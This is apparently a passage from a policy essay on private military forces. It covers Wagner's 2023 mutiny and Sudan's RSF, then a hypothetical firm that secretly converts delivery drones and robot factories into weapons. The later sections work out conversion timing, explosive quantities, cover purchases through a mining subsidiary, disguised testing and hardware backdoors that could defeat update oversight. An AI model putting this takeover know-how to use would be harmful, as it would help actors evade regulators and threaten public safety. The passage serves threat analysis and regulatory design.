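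Wagner's men then drove several hundred miles and met little or no resistance on the ground, according to Meduza's *Prigozhin's rebellion* (2023). They shot down several helicopters and a military plane. Ukrainian officials later said Putin gave no orders for most of the day, and CIA director William Burns said Russia's security services and leaders seemed "adrift". Ukraine was not a neutral observer, but the slow response is consistent with both accounts. Prigozhin had also said he was marching against the ministry, not the president, which gave officers an excuse to wait. American officials suspected that some generals sympathised with him. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said he and Putin had thought the quarrel would "just go away on its own".

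It is less clear why Prigozhin stopped. Lukashenko, who negotiated with him by telephone, gave an account that flattered himself. He said Prigozhin dropped his demands for a meeting with Putin and the dismissal of Shoigu and Gerasimov, and agreed to move to Belarus. British security sources said Russian agencies had threatened the families of Wagner's leaders. Shoigu and Gerasimov were not in Rostov, and although Prigozhin claimed that half the army was ready to join him, no army unit publicly did so. The Institute for the Study of War thought he could probably have reached the edge of Moscow, but holding the city with part of a force of 25,000 would have been much harder.

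Two months later Prigozhin was dead and the Russian government was dividing up his companies. Threats against families and offers of a pardon may have helped stop him, but neither would work on autonomous drones. The authorities could still threaten the person giving the orders. A drone maker that produced its own munitions also wouldn't depend on the army for them, as Wagner did for shells.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

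Ten weeks before Wagner's march, another openly known force, Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), turned on the state and did not stop. Omar al-Bashir's government had created the RSF in 2013 from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. The RSF gave Bashir a cheap fighting force and a counterweight to the army, which he had reason to fear. A 2017 law gave it official status but left it largely autonomous. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, also built up a large gold business.

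The RSF failed as a counterweight to the army in April 2019, when its leader, Hemedti, joined the generals who removed Bashir. In October 2021 the RSF and the army together pushed out the civilians they had been sharing power with. By early 2023 estimates of the RSF's strength reached about 100,000 fighters, and foreign diplomats were trying to negotiate its merger into the army. The army wanted the merger completed in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April, and the two sides still disagree about who started it.

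The RSF was easy to detect because it had a legal status, uniforms and bases in the capital, but its size had made any attempt to control it dangerous. In both Sudan and Russia, the crisis came when the army tried to absorb the rival force, much as the threat of a police raid prompted Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. A government that waits until a private force is strong before acting against it may provoke the attack it wants to prevent. Acting earlier is safer, but at that stage the force looks less threatening and may still be doing something the government wants.

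### Factories that change their purpose late

Wagner's men and weapons were well known by 2023. Only its leader's intentions changed, and foreign agencies learned of that a few days before his mutiny. The company in Forethought's corporate scenario would likewise build its factories openly and switch them to weapons late, so outsiders would know about the factories but might have little warning of the switch. In 2001, Roberts made a related point about chemical and biological weapons, that civilian industry gives states a latent capability they could use to break out of a treaty.

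A company could convert delivery drones into weapons very quickly. Suppose it makes 10,000 drones a month and needs ten minutes to fit each with a small charge and load new software. Arming a month's output would take 1,667 hours of work, or about 17 hours at 100 workstations. The company may also have thousands of drones already in service that it could recall and arm. Investigators would have to detect the conversion in less than a day, and satellite images and electricity records would show no change before it began.

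Governments license and track explosives, which works well for detecting large weapons, since warheads for 10,000 Shaheds would weigh at least 400 tonnes. But half a kilogram may be enough to kill a person at close range, and 10,000 charges of that size would weigh only five tonnes. A large quarry can use that much in a single blast, so a company with a mining subsidiary could probably explain the purchase. Robots that carried guns or blocked doors would not need explosives.

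Testing could also expose the plotters, because a force that has never practised may fail when it is used. But most of the tests would look like ordinary commercial work. Companies already fly thousands of drones together in light shows, and delivery drones have to find particular addresses and avoid people on the way. Only the fuses and charges would need live trials, perhaps a few dozen, and a company that also had a lawful defence contract could hold those on a military range.

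Command software leaves almost no physical trace. Engineers could write it, or have an AI write it, in a data centre the company runs for other purposes, and send it to the machines in an ordinary update. Regulators could require an independent body to approve any update to a large fleet, so that no single executive could change what 10,000 robots do. This would seriously hinder a hurried plot, but it would be less effective against a manufacturer that had planned ahead, because the manufacturer designs the hardware and could build in a backdoor. Inspectors would have to examine the chips as well as the code, and might still miss the backdoor.

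Licensing looks more promising because it doesn't depend on discovering anyone's intentions. A government could license robot factories according to what they can produce, as Forethought suggests, and attach conditions such as resident inspectors, a ban on explosives at the site and a limit on how many finished machines one owner may store. Officials could then act on a breach without first proving a plot, which could remove much of the delay caused by doubt about intent. Koch and colleagues advise governments to work out in advance which violations are likely and how they would respond.

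Detecting a private force would do much less to stop it if the government found it useful. A government that relied on a company's robots for its economy or army might waive the limits on them, and a head of state could exempt a favoured supplier. The Russian state paid the Wagner Group's wages even though the group was illegal under Russian law throughout its rise.
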